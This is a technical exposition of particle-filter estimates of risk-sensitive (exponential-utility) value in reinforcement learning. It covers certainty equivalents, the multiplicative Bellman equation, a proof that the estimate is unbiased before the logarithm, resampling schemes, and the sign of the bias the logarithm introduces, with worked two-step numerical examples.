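# Particle estimates of risk-sensitive value: finite-sample bias, consistency and the limit at zero risk parameter

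## Risk-sensitive value and the problem of estimating it

Reinforcement learning studies agents that learn from rewards how to act. The usual measure of an agent is its expected return, which is the total reward per attempt, averaged over many attempts. Two ways of acting can have the same expected return but very different spreads of results, and in finance, medicine or robotics the spread can matter as much as the average. Risk-sensitive reinforcement learning includes the spread in the objective, most commonly through exponential utility. This summarizes the whole distribution of returns as a single number, the risk-sensitive value, with one parameter that sets how strongly risk is avoided or sought.

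The risk-sensitive value contains the logarithm of an expectation. We can compute it exactly if we know every probability in the environment, but if we can only run simulations, we have to estimate it. Taking the logarithm of an unbiased estimate of the expectation introduces bias. Particle methods produce one such estimate by running K simulated trajectories in parallel and copying or dropping them according to the rewards they collect.

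The setting is a Markov decision process with finitely many states and actions and a fixed policy π. At each time t = 0, 1, ..., T the agent is in a state S_t, draws an action A_t from π(·|S_t), and receives a reward R_t that depends on S_t and A_t. By the Markov property, the distribution of the next state, p(·|S_t, A_t), depends only on the current state and action. One run of this process is a trajectory, and its return is G = R_0 + ... + R_T, the sum of the rewards over a horizon of n = T + 1 steps. Since the policy is fixed, G is just a random variable.

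### Utility and the certainty equivalent

A utility function u is an increasing function that converts payoffs into scores, and a decision maker who follows u prefers the gamble with the higher expected score. *Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Criteria* (Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz, 2023) compares two lotteries. One pays 1000 with probability 0.05 and otherwise nothing; the other pays 50 for sure. Both have a mean of 50, and most people take the sure 50. A decision maker with a concave u does the same, one with a convex u prefers the risky lottery, and one with a linear u is indifferent.

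Expected utility has no natural unit, since u and 3u + 7 rank all gambles identically. To express the value of a gamble G in units of reward, we can use the sure payment that has the same utility as the gamble, u⁻¹(E[u(G)]), which economists call the certainty equivalent. *Particle Value Functions* (Maddison, Lawson and colleagues, 2017), which introduced the particle estimate, describes it as the smallest certain return an agent would accept in place of one run in the environment.

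Exponential utility is u(x) = sgn(β) exp(βx), where the sign keeps u increasing when β is negative. Setting u(v) equal to E[u(G)] cancels the sign and leaves exp(βv) = E[exp(βG)], so the certainty equivalent is

V_β = (1/β) log E[exp(βG)].

At β = 0 the formula reads 0/0, and the convention V_0 = E[G] fills the gap. A positive risk parameter β favours high returns and a negative one penalises low returns. For the lottery with the prize of 1000, V_β is 82.4 at β = 0.001 and 32.1 at β = −0.001. (Much of the literature writes the risk-averse case with a minus sign in the exponent, or works with costs instead of rewards, so signs need checking from paper to paper.)

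An advantage of the exponential utility over other concave or convex functions is that adding a constant c to every return raises the value by exactly c. This is because E[exp(β(G + c))] = exp(βc) E[exp(βG)], the logarithm turns the factor exp(βc) into a term βc, and division by β leaves c. Maddison and colleagues point out that, in a sequential problem, an agent that may stop at any step and take its value in cash therefore makes the same decision however much reward it has already collected. With a general utility, the accumulated reward affects the choice, so the analyst has to include it in the state.

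The converse also holds. *Partially Observable Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes* (Bäuerle and Rieder, 2015) approximates the certainty equivalent of a small gamble centred on x by the mean minus ½ ℓ(x) times the variance, where ℓ = −u″/u′ is the Arrow–Pratt coefficient of absolute risk aversion. If adding a constant to any gamble is to add the same constant to its certainty equivalent, ℓ must be the same at every x. The only increasing functions with that property are exponentials and straight lines, up to a change of scale and origin. This property is somewhat unrealistic, because it means that a millionaire and a pauper with the same β treat the same bet identically.

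Multiplying the return by a constant, unlike adding one, changes the risk attitude. For c > 0, the value of cG at risk parameter β is c times the value of G at risk parameter cβ. Doubling all the rewards therefore has the same effect on risk attitude as doubling β, so whether β is small depends on the size of the returns.

### How the value depends on β

Most of the properties of V_β follow from Jensen's inequality, by which E[φ(X)] ≥ φ(E[X]) for convex φ and E[φ(X)] ≤ φ(E[X]) for concave φ. For example, the logarithm is concave, so if X is 1 or 9 with equal probability, the average of log X, which is log 3, is less than the logarithm of the average, which is log 5.

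First, V_β never decreases as β rises. For 0 < α < β, applying Jensen's inequality to the variable exp(αG) and the convex function x^(β/α) gives E[exp(βG)] ≥ (E[exp(αG)])^(β/α). Taking logarithms and dividing by β then gives V_β ≥ V_α. The same argument applied to −G covers two negative parameters, and because the logarithm is concave, V_β is at most E[G] for negative β and at least E[G] for positive β. *Beyond Expectation* (Jonnalagadda, Namboori et al., 2026) proves the same result by showing that the derivative of V_β is D(Q_β‖P)/β² for β ≠ 0. Here P is the distribution of the return, Q_β is the same distribution with each outcome reweighted in proportion to exp(βG), and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures the difference between two distributions. D is never negative, and the derivative is strictly positive unless the return is constant. In the lottery at β = 0.001, the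 reweighting raises the chance of the prize from 5% to 12.5%.

Second, V_β tends to the best possible return as β → ∞ and to the worst as β → −∞. For the upper limit, V_β cannot exceed the largest return G_max, and if G_max has probability p then E[exp(βG)] ≥ p exp(βG_max), so V_β ≥ G_max + (log p)/β. The last term is negative and shrinks in proportion to 1/β. This limit barely depends on the probability of the best outcome. At β = 0.1, for example, the lottery is worth 970, although it pays nothing with probability 0.95.

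Near β = 0 the value is close to a mean plus a variance term. The function log E[exp(βG)] has the Taylor series βκ₁ + β²κ₂/2 + β³κ₃/6 + ..., whose coefficients are the cumulants of G. The first cumulant is the mean, the second is the variance and the third is E[(G − E[G])³], which measures lopsidedness. Dividing by β gives

V_β = E[G] + (β/2) Var(G) + (β²/6) κ₃ + O(β³).

Stopping after the variance term leaves an error of order β². *Risk-Sensitive Exponential Actor Critic* (Granados and Pacheco, 2026) gives this order. Maddison and colleagues (2017) write the remainder as o(β²), meaning that it vanishes faster than β², but this holds only when κ₃ = 0, as it does for a symmetric distribution. For the lottery, the variance is 47,500 and κ₃/6 is about 7.13 million. The error of the mean-plus-variance formula, divided by β², is 8.67 million at β = 0.001 and 7.27 million at β = 0.0001, so it is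 approaching κ₃/6 rather than zero. The mistake does not affect the 2017 paper's argument, which needs the expansion only to show that V_β is continuous at zero.

Jonnalagadda and colleagues also give bounds that hold at every β. If the return always lies in an interval of length L, then V_β differs from E[G] by at most |β|L²/8, and from the mean-plus-variance formula by at most β²L³/48. For the lottery at β = 0.001, the bounds are 125 and 20.8, while the actual differences are 32.4 and 8.7. The bounds are loose here, but they require only the range of the return.

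### The multiplicative Bellman equation

When the transition probabilities are available, a backward recursion gives V_β exactly. Let M_k(s) be the expectation of exp(β × remaining return) from state s with k rewards still to come, and set M_0 = 1. Then

M_k(s) = Σ_a π(a|s) exp(βr(s,a)) Σ_s′ p(s′|s,a) M_{k−1}(s′),

and V_β from starting state s is (1/β) log M_n(s). This is the multiplicative Bellman equation: each reward enters as a factor, where the ordinary Bellman equation for expected return adds it. (In the version that Maddison and colleagues print, the value on the right-hand side carries the current state s where the successor s′ belongs.) The equation is linear in M. Written for the value itself, it becomes

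V_k(s) = (1/β) log Σ_a,s′ π(a|s) p(s′|s,a) exp(βr(s,a) + βV_{k−1}(s′)),

with the averaging trapped inside a logarithm.

### Static and nested criteria

So far every reward has counted equally, but many models multiply the reward at time t by γ^t, with a discount factor γ below 1. Exponential utility then gives two different criteria. The static criterion is the certainty equivalent of the whole discounted return, (1/β) log E[exp(β Σ γ^t R_t)]. The nested criterion takes a certainty equivalent at every step, through the recursion U(s) = r(s) + γ (1/β) log E[exp(βU(s′))], where r(s) is the reward under a policy that picks one action in each state.

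The scaling rule above explains why the static and nested criteria differ. The value of a discounted future return γG′ at risk parameter β is γ times the value of G′ at risk parameter γβ. Under the static criterion, the effective risk parameter therefore shrinks to γβ after one step and γ²β after two, so the agent becomes closer to risk-neutral over time, while the nested criterion keeps the parameter at β. Without discounting, the two criteria coincide, as Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz note.

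They also work through an example from Jaquette (1976), *A Utility Criterion for Markov Decision Processes*, in which the two criteria have different optimal policies. Every second period the agent chooses between a gamble that pays 0 or 4 with equal probability and a safer one that pays 1 with probability 0.9 and 5 with probability 0.1. The discount factor is ½ and β = −1. Under the nested criterion, the best policy is to take the safer gamble every time. Under the static criterion, it is to take the safer gamble once and the riskier one from then on. The safer gamble is better only while the size of the effective risk parameter exceeds about 0.456, and by the second choice that size has fallen to 0.25.

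Jonnalagadda and colleagues prove that, for a fixed policy, the nested value is at least the static value when β > 0 and at most the static value when β < 0, and that the gap shrinks at least in proportion to |β| as β goes to zero. The nested criterion suits optimisation because it has a single fixed-point equation and a best policy that does not change over time. The particle estimate approximates the static value, which V_β always denotes here. The formula for V_β stays the same with a discount factor, provided that R_t is the discounted reward.

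### From Howard and Matheson to current work

The field starts with *Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes* by Howard and Matheson (1972), which maximised the certainty equivalent of a process with constant risk sensitivity, using value iteration for finite durations and policy iteration for infinite ones. Evan Porteus introduced the version with a fixed risk parameter at each step in 1975, and Jaquette treated the discounted static criterion in 1976. These works all assumed a known model. Methods that learn from samples came around 2001, when Vivek Borkar published algorithms for long-run average reward. Thoppe, Naskar and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Exponential Utility*, extended such learning to the discounted problem in Porteus's form. The objective has recently been used to train language models. *Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large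 Language Models* (2025) uses it to move from mean reward towards maximum reward and so encourage exploration, and *CurveRL* (2026) treats it as one of a wider family of utilities, none of which is always best.

### Estimating the value from samples

The bias of an estimate is its expectation minus the quantity it estimates. The payoff of one play of the lottery, as an estimate of V_β at β = 0.001, has a bias of 50 − 82.4 = −32.4. The variance of an estimate is its expected squared distance from its expectation. For the average payoff over K independent plays, the variance is 47,500/K. An estimate is consistent if it converges to its target as K grows, so the average payoff is a consistent estimate of the mean, 50. Unbiasedness and consistency are separate properties. For example, the payoff of the first play alone is an unbiased estimate of the mean, but it does not become more accurate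 as K grows.

The first of these examples is what happens when one estimates V_β from a single trajectory. The natural estimate is (1/β) log exp(βG), which equals G, so its expectation is E[G] whatever the risk parameter β.

Using a different function of one trajectory does not remove this bias. Suppose the lottery pays its prize of 1000 with unknown probability p, and let f(G) be any estimate computed from the return G of one play. Its expectation, (1 − p)f(0) + p f(1000), is a straight line in p. The target, (1/β) log(1 − p + p exp(1000β)), is a curve, so the two can agree at no more than two values of p. With a fixed number K of independent plays, the expectation is a polynomial in p of degree at most K. The target is not a polynomial, so the estimate still cannot be unbiased for every p.

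One way to avoid the bias is to work on the exponential scale, where exp(βG) from one trajectory is an unbiased estimate of E[exp(βG)]. Similarly, Thoppe and colleagues note that one sampled next state gives a usable estimate of the right-hand side of the multiplicative equation, but not of its logarithmic form. One of their algorithms therefore keeps a separate, faster-moving average of the exponentials and takes the logarithm of that average.

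The exponential scale can also cause numerical overflow. At β = 1, the exponential of a return of 800 is too large for double-precision arithmetic. Granados and Pacheco trained a network to predict exponentiated returns directly on CartPole, a standard pole-balancing task, at four values of β. The predictions were almost zero for negative β and orders of magnitude too large for positive β, and only one of the four settings led to a good policy.

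Rare outcomes also make the expectation hard to estimate. In Thoppe and colleagues' example of risk aversion, an action has a 1% chance of leading to a state worth −100 and otherwise leads to one worth 0. With a risk parameter of −0.1, the expectation of the exponential is 0.01 × e¹⁰ + 0.99, or about 221, and the rare state contributes 220 of that. A sample of 50 transitions has about a 60% chance of missing the rare state, in which case the estimate is 1.

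Averaging exp(βG) over K trajectories before taking the logarithm gives a consistent estimate of V_β, but the estimate is biased at any fixed K unless the return is constant. When the trajectories are independent, a long horizon makes the rare-outcome problem worse, because a few lucky or unlucky runs can dominate the average. Maddison and colleagues instead make the trajectories interact by resampling them after each reward.

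## The particle estimator and its exactness before the logarithm

Resampling comes from the particle filter, a statistical method for following something hidden through noisy measurements, such as a ship through radar readings. In the usual setting, a hidden Markov model, a hidden state X_t moves at random from one step to the next, and at each step we see an observation y_t with probability q(y_t|X_t). The likelihood is the probability of the whole sequence of observations under the model, E[q(y_0|X_0) × ... × q(y_T|X_T)], where the expectation is over the hidden state's possible paths. There are usually too many paths to sum over, so the bootstrap particle filter, which Gordon, Salmond and Smith introduced in 1993, estimates the likelihood from K simulated paths. At every step it moves each path forward at random, weights it by the probability of the new observation, and draws K new paths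 from the old ones in proportion to the weights.

The exponential of a sum is a product, so E[exp(βG)] = E[exp(βR_0) × ... × exp(βR_T)], which has the same form as the likelihood. Maddison and colleagues therefore run a particle filter with the pair (S_t, A_t) as the hidden state and exp(βR_t) in place of the likelihood of an observation. This factor can exceed 1, unlike a probability, but that is not a problem because dividing all the weights at one step by the same constant leaves the resampling probabilities unchanged and divides the estimate by that constant.

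Parts of this idea are older. Toussaint and Storkey treated rewards as observations in 2006, and *Linear Variance Bounds for Particle Approximations of Time-Homogeneous Feynman-Kac Formulae* (Whiteley, Kantas and Jasra, 2011) lists risk-sensitive control among the applications of particle approximations. The new step in 2017 was to treat the logarithm of the filter's estimate as a return and train policies on it.

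### The algorithm

Fix a starting state s, a risk parameter β other than zero and a number of particles K. The algorithm has seven steps.

1. Start: place all K particles in state s and set t = 0.
2. Simulate: for each particle i, draw an action A_t^i from the policy and record the reward R_t^i.
3. Weight: give particle i the weight w_t^i = exp(βR_t^i).
4. Average: compute Z_t = (w_t^1 + ... + w_t^K)/K.
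5. Resample: for each of the K places in the next generation, draw a parent from the present particles, choosing particle j with probability w_t^j/(K Z_t). Then draw the new particle's state from p(·|S_t^j, A_t^j).
6. Repeat: increase t by 1 and go back to step 2, until the particles have collected the last reward, R_T. There is no need to resample after that.
7. Return (1/β)(log Z_0 + log Z_1 + ... + log Z_T).

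(The pseudocode in the 2017 paper ends the main loop at K, where it should end at T.)

The product Ẑ_K = Z_0 × ... × Z_T is the exponential-scale estimate. Step 7 gives the particle estimate, (1/β) log Ẑ_K. It varies from run to run, and its expectation is the particle value V_β,K, called the particle value function in the 2017 paper.

A parent may have several children or none. When β is positive, particles with high rewards tend to have more children, and when β is negative, those with low rewards do. Two children of the same parent start from the same state and action but draw their next states and actions separately, so their trajectories usually diverge.

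Step 7 adds logarithms, so the computer never forms the product, which avoids most overflow. If a return of 800 at β = 1 consists of 100 rewards of 8, each weight is only about 2,981, and the logarithms sum to 800. A single very large reward could still cause an overflow. Subtracting the largest exponent from every exponent before exponentiating, and adding it back after taking the logarithm, prevents this.

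The algorithm needs a simulator that can restart from any state a particle has reached. Restarting this way is easy in a computer game with save files but impossible with a physical robot.

### A two-step example

In a two-step example, a fair coin picks option A, which pays +1 and then −3, or option B, which pays 0 both times. We chose these rewards so that A looks better after one step but is worse after two. The return G is −2 or 0 with equal probability, so E[G] = −1. At β = 1, E[exp(G)] = ½(e⁻² + 1) = 0.5677.

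With K = 2 there are three cases after the first draw.

| First draw | Probability | Z_0 | Chance that a new particle copies A | Expected Z_1 | Expected product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both A | 1/4 | 2.7183 | 1 | 0.0498 | 0.1353 |
| Both B | 1/4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| One of each | 1/2 | 1.8591 | 0.7311 | 0.3053 | 0.5677 |

In the mixed case the weights are e and 1, so Z_0 = (e + 1)/2 = 1.8591, and each new particle copies A with probability e/(e + 1) = 0.7311. A copy of A then has weight e⁻³ = 0.0498 and a copy of B has weight 1. The expected Z_1 is therefore 0.7311 × 0.0498 + 0.2689 × 1 = 0.3053, and multiplying by Z_0 gives 0.5677. Averaging over the three cases gives

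¼ × 0.1353 + ¼ × 1 + ½ × 0.5677 = 0.5677,

which is exactly E[exp(G)].

Single runs can be far from this average. In the mixed case the product is 0.0926, 0.9759 or 1.8591, depending on whether two, one or none of the new particles copy A. The largest value occurs in 3.6% of all runs and is greater than any value exp(G) can take, since no trajectory has a return above 0. It occurs when Z_0 contains the good first reward of option A and Z_1 contains only the good second reward of option B.

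Only the product has the right mean. We can factor the exact answer as 0.5677 = 1.8591 × 0.3053, where 0.3053 is the expected second weight after we reweight the options in proportion to exp(R_0). The average of Z_1 over all runs is 0.4151, well above 0.3053. Runs with two Bs have the highest Z_1 and the lowest Z_0, so the errors cancel in the product.

### Comparison with independent rollouts

The obvious alternative is to run K trajectories that do not interact and compute

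(1/β) log[(exp(βG^1) + ... + exp(βG^K))/K],

where G^i is the return of trajectory i. This is the independent-rollout estimate. Maddison and colleagues compare their method with it, under the name of VIMCO, a training method that Mnih and Rezende published in 2016. Before the logarithm it is a plain sample average, so its mean is E[exp(βG)] for every K. In the example with K = 2, the average is 0.1353, 1 or 0.5677 in the three cases, and the overall mean is again 0.5677.

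Independent rollouts multiply the weights along each trajectory and then average over trajectories, whereas the particle filter averages over particles at each step and then multiplies over steps. The particle filter's estimate has the correct mean only because of the resampling. If we skip the resampling in the example but still multiply Z_0 by Z_1, the mixed case gives 1.8591 × 0.5249 = 0.9759 and the overall mean rises to 0.7718.

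Resampling also changes the variance of the average before the logarithm. In the example, this variance is 0.093 for two independent rollouts and 0.247 for two particles, so resampling makes the estimate worse here. *Filtering Variational Objectives* (Maddison, Lawson and colleagues, 2017), a companion paper on training statistical models, describes resampling as greedy, because a particle that the filter drops at step t might have done very well by step T. The example is an extreme case of this. The benefit of resampling appears over long horizons.

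The particle estimate is a sum over time, so we can treat (1/β) log Z_t as a reward that the whole group of particles receives at step t. Maddison and colleagues use this to write a Bellman equation for the group, whose state is the list of all K particle states. The independent-rollout estimate has no such equation because its logarithm applies to complete trajectories.

Independent rollouts can run on separate processors from start to finish, but standard resampling needs the sum of all the weights at every step, so no particle can continue until all the weights have been computed. Murray, Lee and Jacob (2013), in *Parallel resampling in the particle filter*, identify this sum as a potential bottleneck on graphics processors.

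### A dictionary for the Feynman–Kac literature

Most theorems about this estimator are in a branch of probability that uses different terms. A Feynman–Kac formula is the expectation of a product of positive functions along a Markov chain. *A Lognormal Central Limit Theorem for Particle Approximations of Normalizing Constants* (Bérard, Del Moral and Doucet, 2013) gives a compact account of the notation. The terms correspond as follows.

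| Risk-sensitive value | Hidden Markov model | Feynman–Kac |
|---|---|---|
| State and action (S_t, A_t) | Hidden state X_t | State X_t of the chain |
| Environment, then policy | Transition probabilities | Kernel M_t |
| Weight exp(βR_t) | Likelihood of y_t given X_t | Potential G_t |
| E[exp(βG)] | Likelihood of all the data | Normalising constant γ_n(1) |
| Ẑ_K | Estimated likelihood | γ_n^N(1) |
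| Number of particles K | Number of particles | N |

In that literature, G_t is a weight and M_t is a transition rule, but here G is the return and M_k is the expectation in the multiplicative Bellman equation. The n in γ_n(1) is the number of factors in the product, so it equals the horizon T + 1.

In the literature, η_t denotes the distribution of the chain at time t after reweighting by all the earlier potentials. The normalising constant is the product over t of the average potential under η_t, as in the factorisation 1.8591 × 0.3053 above. The particle filter estimates each factor by replacing η_t with the current set of particles.

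If βR_t is never positive, exp(βR_t) can be read as the probability that a traveller survives step t, a picture that comes from Whiteley and colleagues. E[exp(βG)] is then the probability of surviving the whole journey, which is the product of the probabilities of surviving each step given survival of the earlier ones. Z_t estimates the factor for step t, and resampling replaces the travellers who die with copies of survivors.

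### The theorem and its proof

**Theorem.** Take a Markov decision process with finitely many states and actions, a fixed policy and K particles that all start in state s. Then E[Ẑ_K] = E[exp(βG)] for every K ≥ 1, every horizon and every β.

Pierre Del Moral proved a much more general version of the result in Proposition 7.4.1 of the 2004 book *Feynman-Kac Formulae*, by showing that the error is a martingale, a process whose expected next value always equals its present value. Pitt, Silva and colleagues (2010) gave a more elementary proof in *Auxiliary particle filtering within adaptive Metropolis-Hastings sampling*, using repeated conditional expectations. Later work usually cites their 2012 journal article for this proof. The argument below adapts to rewards the shorter version in an appendix of *An Introduction to Twisted Particle Filters and Parameter Estimation* (Ala-Luhtala, Whiteley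 and colleagues, 2015).

The proof needs one extra function. Let h_t(s, a) be the expectation of exp(β × the rewards after time t) for a trajectory that takes action a in state s at time t. No rewards follow time T, so h_T = 1. For earlier times, h_t(s, a) = Σ_s′ p(s′|s, a) M_{T−t}(s′), with M from the multiplicative Bellman equation. We do not need to be able to compute h_t, only to know that it exists. Write h_t^i for its value at particle i, and define

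C_t = Z_0 × ... × Z_{t−1} × (1/K) Σ_i w_t^i h_t^i.

C_t is the estimate so far multiplied by the average, over particles, of the current weight times the expected future factor. At t = 0 there are no earlier averages, so C_0 = (1/K) Σ_i w_0^i h_0^i.

Let F_t be the history of the run up to and including the weights at time t. We prove that E[Ẑ_K | F_t] = C_t for every t, working backwards from the last step.

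At the last step, t = T, every h_T^i is 1, so the average in C_T is Z_T and C_T = Ẑ_K. The claim holds because F_T determines Ẑ_K.

*From t + 1 to t.* Suppose that the claim holds at t + 1. Taking expectations in two stages gives E[Ẑ_K | F_t] = E[C_{t+1} | F_t]. The averages Z_0, ..., Z_t are known at time t, so only the terms w_{t+1}^i h_{t+1}^i are still random. If the parent of particle i is particle j, the expectation of w_{t+1}^i h_{t+1}^i is h_t^j, since h_t^j covers the reward at time t + 1 and all the rewards after it. The parent is j with probability w_t^j/(K Z_t). Therefore

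E[w_{t+1}^i h_{t+1}^i | F_t] = Σ_j w_t^j h_t^j/(K Z_t).

The right-hand side is the same for every i, so it is also the expectation of the average over i. Multiplying by Z_0 × ... × Z_t cancels the Z_t in the denominator and leaves C_t.

*First step.* At t = 0 the claim gives E[Ẑ_K | F_0] = (1/K) Σ_i w_0^i h_0^i. Every particle starts in s, so each term of the sum has expectation E[exp(βG)], and so does the average. ∎

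The cancellation of Z_t is the important part. Resampling divides each weight by the total, which discards the overall size of the weights, and the factor Z_t in the estimate restores it. In the example, C_0 takes the values 0.1353, 1 and 0.5677, the entries in the last column of the first table.

The proof uses the fact that expectations add but doesn't require the particles to be independent, which matters for the choice of resampling scheme. The same argument applies when the particles start in different states s^1, ..., s^K, as the 2017 paper allows. The mean of Ẑ_K is then the average of the exact values M_n(s^i).

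*Multilevel particle filter* (2015) runs the induction forwards instead, in a few lines of Feynman–Kac notation. *Filtering Variational Objectives* sketches a different proof, which compares the particle filter with a second procedure for producing a population of particles. The second procedure includes one trajectory drawn with probabilities reweighted in proportion to exp(βG), never drops it, and runs the other K − 1 particles as usual. For any run, the probability under the second procedure divided by the probability under the filter is Ẑ_K/E[exp(βG)]. The average of this ratio under the filter is the total probability under the second procedure, which is 1.

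We can check this ratio in the example. The filter produces two Bs with probability 0.25. Under the second procedure, the special trajectory is B with probability 0.8808 and the other is B with probability 0.5, so two Bs have probability 0.4404. The ratio 0.4404/0.25 is 1.7616, which matches 1/0.5677.

Because their likelihood estimates are unbiased at every K, particle filters became useful for more than estimating likelihoods. Andrieu, Doucet and Holenstein showed in 2010 that a Markov chain Monte Carlo algorithm, which draws samples from a distribution by a long random walk, can use the filter's estimate in place of the true likelihood and still sample from the correct distribution. With a biased estimate, the algorithm would not generally sample from the correct distribution.

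### Resampling schemes that preserve exactness

Step 5 draws the K parents independently, which is multinomial resampling. The proof uses only the fact that, given the weights, the expected number of children of particle j is K times its share of the total weight. Murray and colleagues state this condition, and any resampling scheme that meets it leaves the mean of Ẑ_K unchanged.

Multinomial resampling meets the condition but adds more noise than necessary. *Mitigating Premature Exploitation in Particle-based Monte Carlo for Inference-Time Scaling* (2025) points out that a particle with a fairly high weight can disappear by chance. In the example's mixed case, A has 73% of the weight but still gets no children 7% of the time.

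The common alternatives spread the draws more evenly. Stratified and systematic resampling lay the weights end to end as segments of a line of length 1, then cut the line into K equal intervals. Stratified resampling draws one random point in each interval, while systematic resampling uses the same random offset in every interval. Each particle gets one child for each point in its segment. Residual resampling first gives each particle the whole-number part of its expected number of children, then draws only the remainder at random.

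*Negative association, ordering and convergence of resampling methods* (2017) lists multinomial, stratified and systematic resampling as unbiased in this sense. According to *Comparison of Resampling Schemes for Particle Filtering*, residual and stratified resampling provably have a lower conditional variance than multinomial resampling for all weights. Systematic resampling has no such proof, but practitioners often prefer it because it is the simplest to program.

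In the mixed case, A should have 2 × 0.7311 = 1.4621 children on average. Systematic resampling gives it two children with probability 0.4621 and one child otherwise, so two copies of B, which led to the estimate of 1.8591, cannot occur. The expected Z_1 is still 0.3053, but the variance of Ẑ_K falls from 0.247 to 0.190.

Many filters resample only when the weights have become uneven. The usual measure of evenness is the effective sample size, 1/Σ_i W_i², where W_i is particle i's share of the total weight. It is K when all the weights are equal and 1 when one particle has all the weight. If the filter skips a resampling step, it multiplies each particle's weight by its next one, and the estimate averages these accumulated products at the next resampling. With no resampling, this is the independent-rollout estimate. *On the role of interaction in sequential Monte Carlo algorithms* (2013)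 treats non-interacting simulation, the bootstrap filter and triggered resampling as one family of algorithms that differ in how much the particles interact.

The sources disagree about whether triggered resampling keeps the estimate unbiased. *Unbiased and Consistent Nested Sampling via Sequential Monte Carlo* (2018) lists it among adaptive steps that do not necessarily preserve unbiasedness. *Filtering Variational Objectives* argues that triggered resampling does preserve unbiasedness if the decision to resample is a deterministic function of the weights, because every pattern of decisions then corresponds to a filter with a fixed resampling schedule.

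The proof above supports the second view once we replace w_t^i in C_t with the accumulated weight and take the product in front only over completed stretches between resamplings. Moving a particle forward without resampling then preserves the expectation of its term, just as resampling preserves the expectation of the average. The decision to resample depends only on F_t, so it is fixed when we take the expectation conditional on F_t. In the example, the effective sample size in the mixed case is 1.65, so a threshold of 1.8 triggers resampling and a threshold of 1 does not. The expected product is 0.5677 with either threshold.

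### Other proposals

The filter can also simulate from different probabilities, known as a proposal, if it corrects the weights. If it draws actions from another policy μ, the weight must be exp(βR_t) × π(A_t|S_t)/μ(A_t|S_t) to keep the mean of Ẑ_K the same. The environment's transition probabilities cancel from the weight, so we do not need to know them. If the coin in the example picks A with probability 0.1 instead of 0.5, the correction factors are 5 for A and 0.5556 for B, and the mean is still 0.1 × 5 × e⁻² + 0.9 × 0.5556 × 1 = 0.5677.

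The proposal μ must give positive probability to every action that π might take. If μ never picked A, the estimate would be 0.5 in every run, and the results would not show that anything was missing.

Pitt and colleagues prove exactness for a wider class, the auxiliary particle filters. These filters choose parent particles with probability proportional to their weight times a guess of how well they will do at the next step, and later divide the guess out. A poor guess increases the variance of the estimate but does not change its mean. Kitagawa (2026), in *Bayesian Optimization of Noisy Log-Likelihoods Evaluated by Particle Filters*, states that the likelihood estimate is unbiased for any proposal and any resampling scheme, as long as the implementation is correct, which is a restrictive condition.

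### What breaks exactness

Some shortcuts violate the condition on the expected number of children. The simplest is to keep only the best particles. If we always fill both places with the particle of larger weight, the mixed case gives 0.0926 and the overall mean falls to 0.3301.

A subtler case is the Metropolis resampler, which Murray and colleagues study because it avoids summing all the weights. Each place in the next generation starts with its own particle as the parent. In each round, it picks a particle at random and switches to it with probability equal to the ratio of that particle's weight to the current parent's, or 1 if the ratio is larger. After infinitely many rounds this is the same as multinomial resampling, but any real run stops earlier, so some error can remain. Murray and colleagues show that each round multiplies the remaining error by at most 1 − (average weight)/(largest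 weight), which is 0.316 in the mixed case.

The table shows the effect of several changes on the two-particle example.

| Version of the filter | Mean of Ẑ_K |
|---|---|
| Multinomial, stratified or systematic resampling | 0.5677 |
| Resampling only below an effective sample size of 1.8 | 0.5677 |
| Metropolis resampling, five rounds | 0.5683 |
| Metropolis resampling, one round | 0.6322 |
| Product of averages without resampling | 0.7718 |
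| Both places to the particle of larger weight | 0.3301 |

The same paper offers a rejection resampler that avoids the sum and remains exact. It accepts a candidate parent with probability equal to the candidate's weight divided by an upper bound on all possible weights, and otherwise tries another at random. Such a bound always exists for bounded rewards, but the method is slow if most weights are far below it.

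Rounding can also cause bias. Murray and colleagues found that the standard schemes are numerically biased in single precision with hundreds of thousands of particles or more, because they depend on long cumulative sums. Double precision avoids this at current particle numbers.

Adaptation is a problem when it changes the process that the particles follow. *Towards Automatic Model Comparison* (2013) warns that the estimate need not be unbiased if the algorithm uses the current particles to tune itself, for example to choose the next distribution or the size of the random moves. The proof requires h_t to be a fixed function of a particle's own state and action. If future moves depend on the whole population, a particle's expected future also depends on the other particles, and the induction fails. A policy that changes during the run in response to the particles would have the same effect.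 *Unbiased and Consistent Nested Sampling via Sequential Monte Carlo* avoids the problem by running the adaptive version once, saving the values it chose, and running the filter again with those values fixed.

The number of simulations must not depend on the results either, unless the formula corrects for it. This matters when some outcomes are forbidden and have weight zero, because all K particles may then die at the same step, making Ẑ_K 0 and its logarithm −∞. *The Alive Particle Filter* (2013) avoids this by simulating until N particles are alive, which takes some number τ of attempts. The natural estimate of the survival chance, N/τ, is too high on average because the last attempt is always a success. With a true chance of ½ and N = 2, its mean is 0.614. Using (N − 1)/(τ − 1) instead gives a mean of exactly ½, and the paper proves that the product of estimates with this correction is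 unbiased. *Particle filter with rejection control and unbiased estimator of the marginal likelihood* (2019) makes a similar correction for a filter that rejects and redraws particles with low weights. It divides the sum of the weights by the number of simulated moves minus one, and the proof is again by backward induction.

### Combining several runs

An average of unbiased estimates is unbiased, so we can combine several runs of the filter by averaging their values of Ẑ_K and then taking the logarithm. Pitt and colleagues suggest this when several processors are available, with one filter on each. In the example, the average of Ẑ_K over many runs approaches 0.5677, and its logarithm approaches V_1 = −0.566. If we average the returned logarithms instead, the result approaches the particle value V_1,K, which still includes the bias from the logarithm.

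## The bias introduced by the logarithm

The exponential-scale estimate Ẑ_K has the correct mean, but the algorithm returns its logarithm divided by β. On average, the returned value is too low when β is positive and too high when β is negative. For large K, the size of the bias is roughly the relative variance of Ẑ_K (its variance divided by the square of its mean) divided by 2|β|. The direction of the bias is the same at every K, but the formula for its size can be badly wrong when returns vary widely.

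### The sign of the bias

**Theorem.** For every K ≥ 1, the particle value V_β,K is at most V_β if β > 0 and at least V_β if β < 0. Equality holds only if Ẑ_K takes the same value in every run.

*Proof.* Let m = E[exp(βG)]. The graph of the logarithm lies below its tangent at m, so log x ≤ log m + (x − m)/m for every x > 0, with equality only at x = m. Put x = Ẑ_K and take expectations. Since E[Ẑ_K] = m, the last term vanishes and E[log Ẑ_K] ≤ log m. The inequality is strict if Ẑ_K differs from m with positive probability. Dividing by β preserves the inequality when β is positive and reverses it when β is negative. ∎

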